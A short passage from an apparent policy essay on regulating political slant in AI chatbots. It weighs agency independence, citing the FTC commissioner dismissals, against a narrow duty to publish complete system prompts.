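Fixed terms and seats for both parties would help less than they once seemed to. The FTC was supposed to have both, until Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging misconduct. It would be safer to write the duty so narrowly that a partisan enforcer could do little with it. An official who may only ask whether a published prompt is complete and up to date can harass a company with paperwork, but can't force it to make its chatbot more favorable to the president. However, a duty this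 narrow would miss most slant added in training.
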